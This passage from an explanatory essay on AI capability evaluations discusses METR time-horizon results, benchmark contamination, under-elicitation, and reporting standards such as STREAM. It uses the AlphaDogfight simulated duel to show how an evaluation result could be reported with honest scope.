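In its November 2026 work, METR found a similar split between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgment. Kinniment and colleagues report a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks and improvement on work that is harder to score. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

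Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which come closer to a field test. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this pattern a "jagged frontier". The research tasks, on which the agents succeeded about half the time, are roughly 7 to 14 times shorter than METR's 27-hour figure. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison indicates the gap only roughly.

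Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is larger. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The benchmark horizons come from converting one measure of ability into another, which adds uncertainty. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of a company's tasks were like that, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

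### Do evaluations overstate or understate danger?

Critics who think evaluations overstate danger have good evidence. In the biology trial, models gave little of the help that experts had expected from exam scores, and maintainers rejected much of the code that automated graders had passed. Models may also have seen a test's problems in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, because scores increasingly reflected such exposure. A company can also benefit from seeming to own something dangerous. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who complained that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. That is a fair complaint about any score, including Falco's.

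Other critics think evaluations understate danger because testers don't put enough effort into *elicitation*, or drawing out what a model can do. METR used a basic agent with few special tools in its 2025 study and says its results are not an upper limit. A determined attacker could spend months improving the instructions and software around a model. Heron's agents stopped improving in early 2020 and started again only after the company changed its training method. A test during that pause would have badly underestimated them.

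In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to criticism of an earlier explainer on the model and answers, "I'm 50/50 on that." The evidence may not allow a more precise answer to such a general question about overstatement.

Both criticisms can apply to the same test, which may leave out the difficult manual work and also use a poorly equipped model. These errors have opposite effects, but they may differ in size, so evaluators can't assume that they cancel out.

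Evaluators can design a better test if they specify who might do the harm. An untrained individual would probably use the model clumsily, so a trial with ordinary beginners should include clumsy use. If the concern is a well-funded group, clumsy use is a flaw in the test. Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by giving the model more time, attempts and tools in stages. If its score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower limit on the model's capability. They can check for lack of realism by adding an active defender or removing a convenient piece of information and seeing how far the score falls.

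### What an evaluation report should contain

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found many weaknesses. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. The review's eight recommendations include defining the ability before testing it, choosing tasks that represent it, analyzing errors and justifying the claims drawn from the scores.

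An error analysis can also examine wins. In AlphaDogfight, it would have shown that Falco won more through aim than positioning, so "better at dogfighting" is a doubtful description of what the tournament measured.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. Under STREAM, AI developers should report which threat a test is relevant to, how they graded it, which model they tested, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how people did on the same tasks. They should also report the uncertainty in the score and what result would have changed their conclusion. Much of the confusion over Mythos Preview came from missing or overlooked details of this kind, such as which version someone had tested.

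A reporting standard can't fix a bad test. A gun duel tests only gun dueling, however well it is documented. Some details, such as the X-62A's scores, are too dangerous or too secret to publish, so an independent group has to see them instead. For example, Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its security incidents with access to internal transcripts and staff.

STREAM's criterion of stating what would change the conclusion is probably the hardest to meet honestly after the fact. The biology trial's organizers handled this well by registering the main outcome in advance and collecting forecasts from specialists and experienced forecasters. The average forecasts were success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, so everyone could see that the result was a surprise, and in which direction.

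### The claim that 5–0 would have supported

Under rules like these, DARPA could have published the AlphaDogfight result as follows:

> One fixed version of Falco won five of five simulated gun duels against one experienced F-16 pilot. Falco received exact data on both aircraft, the simulator replaced the gun with a narrow cone, and debris did no damage. Falco had trained in this simulator for the equivalent of 31 years, while the pilot had no comparable practice in it. If the fights were independent, we can be 95% confident that Falco's win rate against this pilot under these rules is at least 55%. The match did not test sensors, missiles, teamwork or a real aircraft. Agents of this kind could barely fly nine months ago, so we recommend testing them in a real aircraft soon and preparing in case other countries build them.

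DARPA could also have said beforehand what would weaken the result, such as pilots winning half their fights after two weeks of practice.

The claim even fits in a headline: "AI beats F-16 pilot in simulated gun duel with perfect information."
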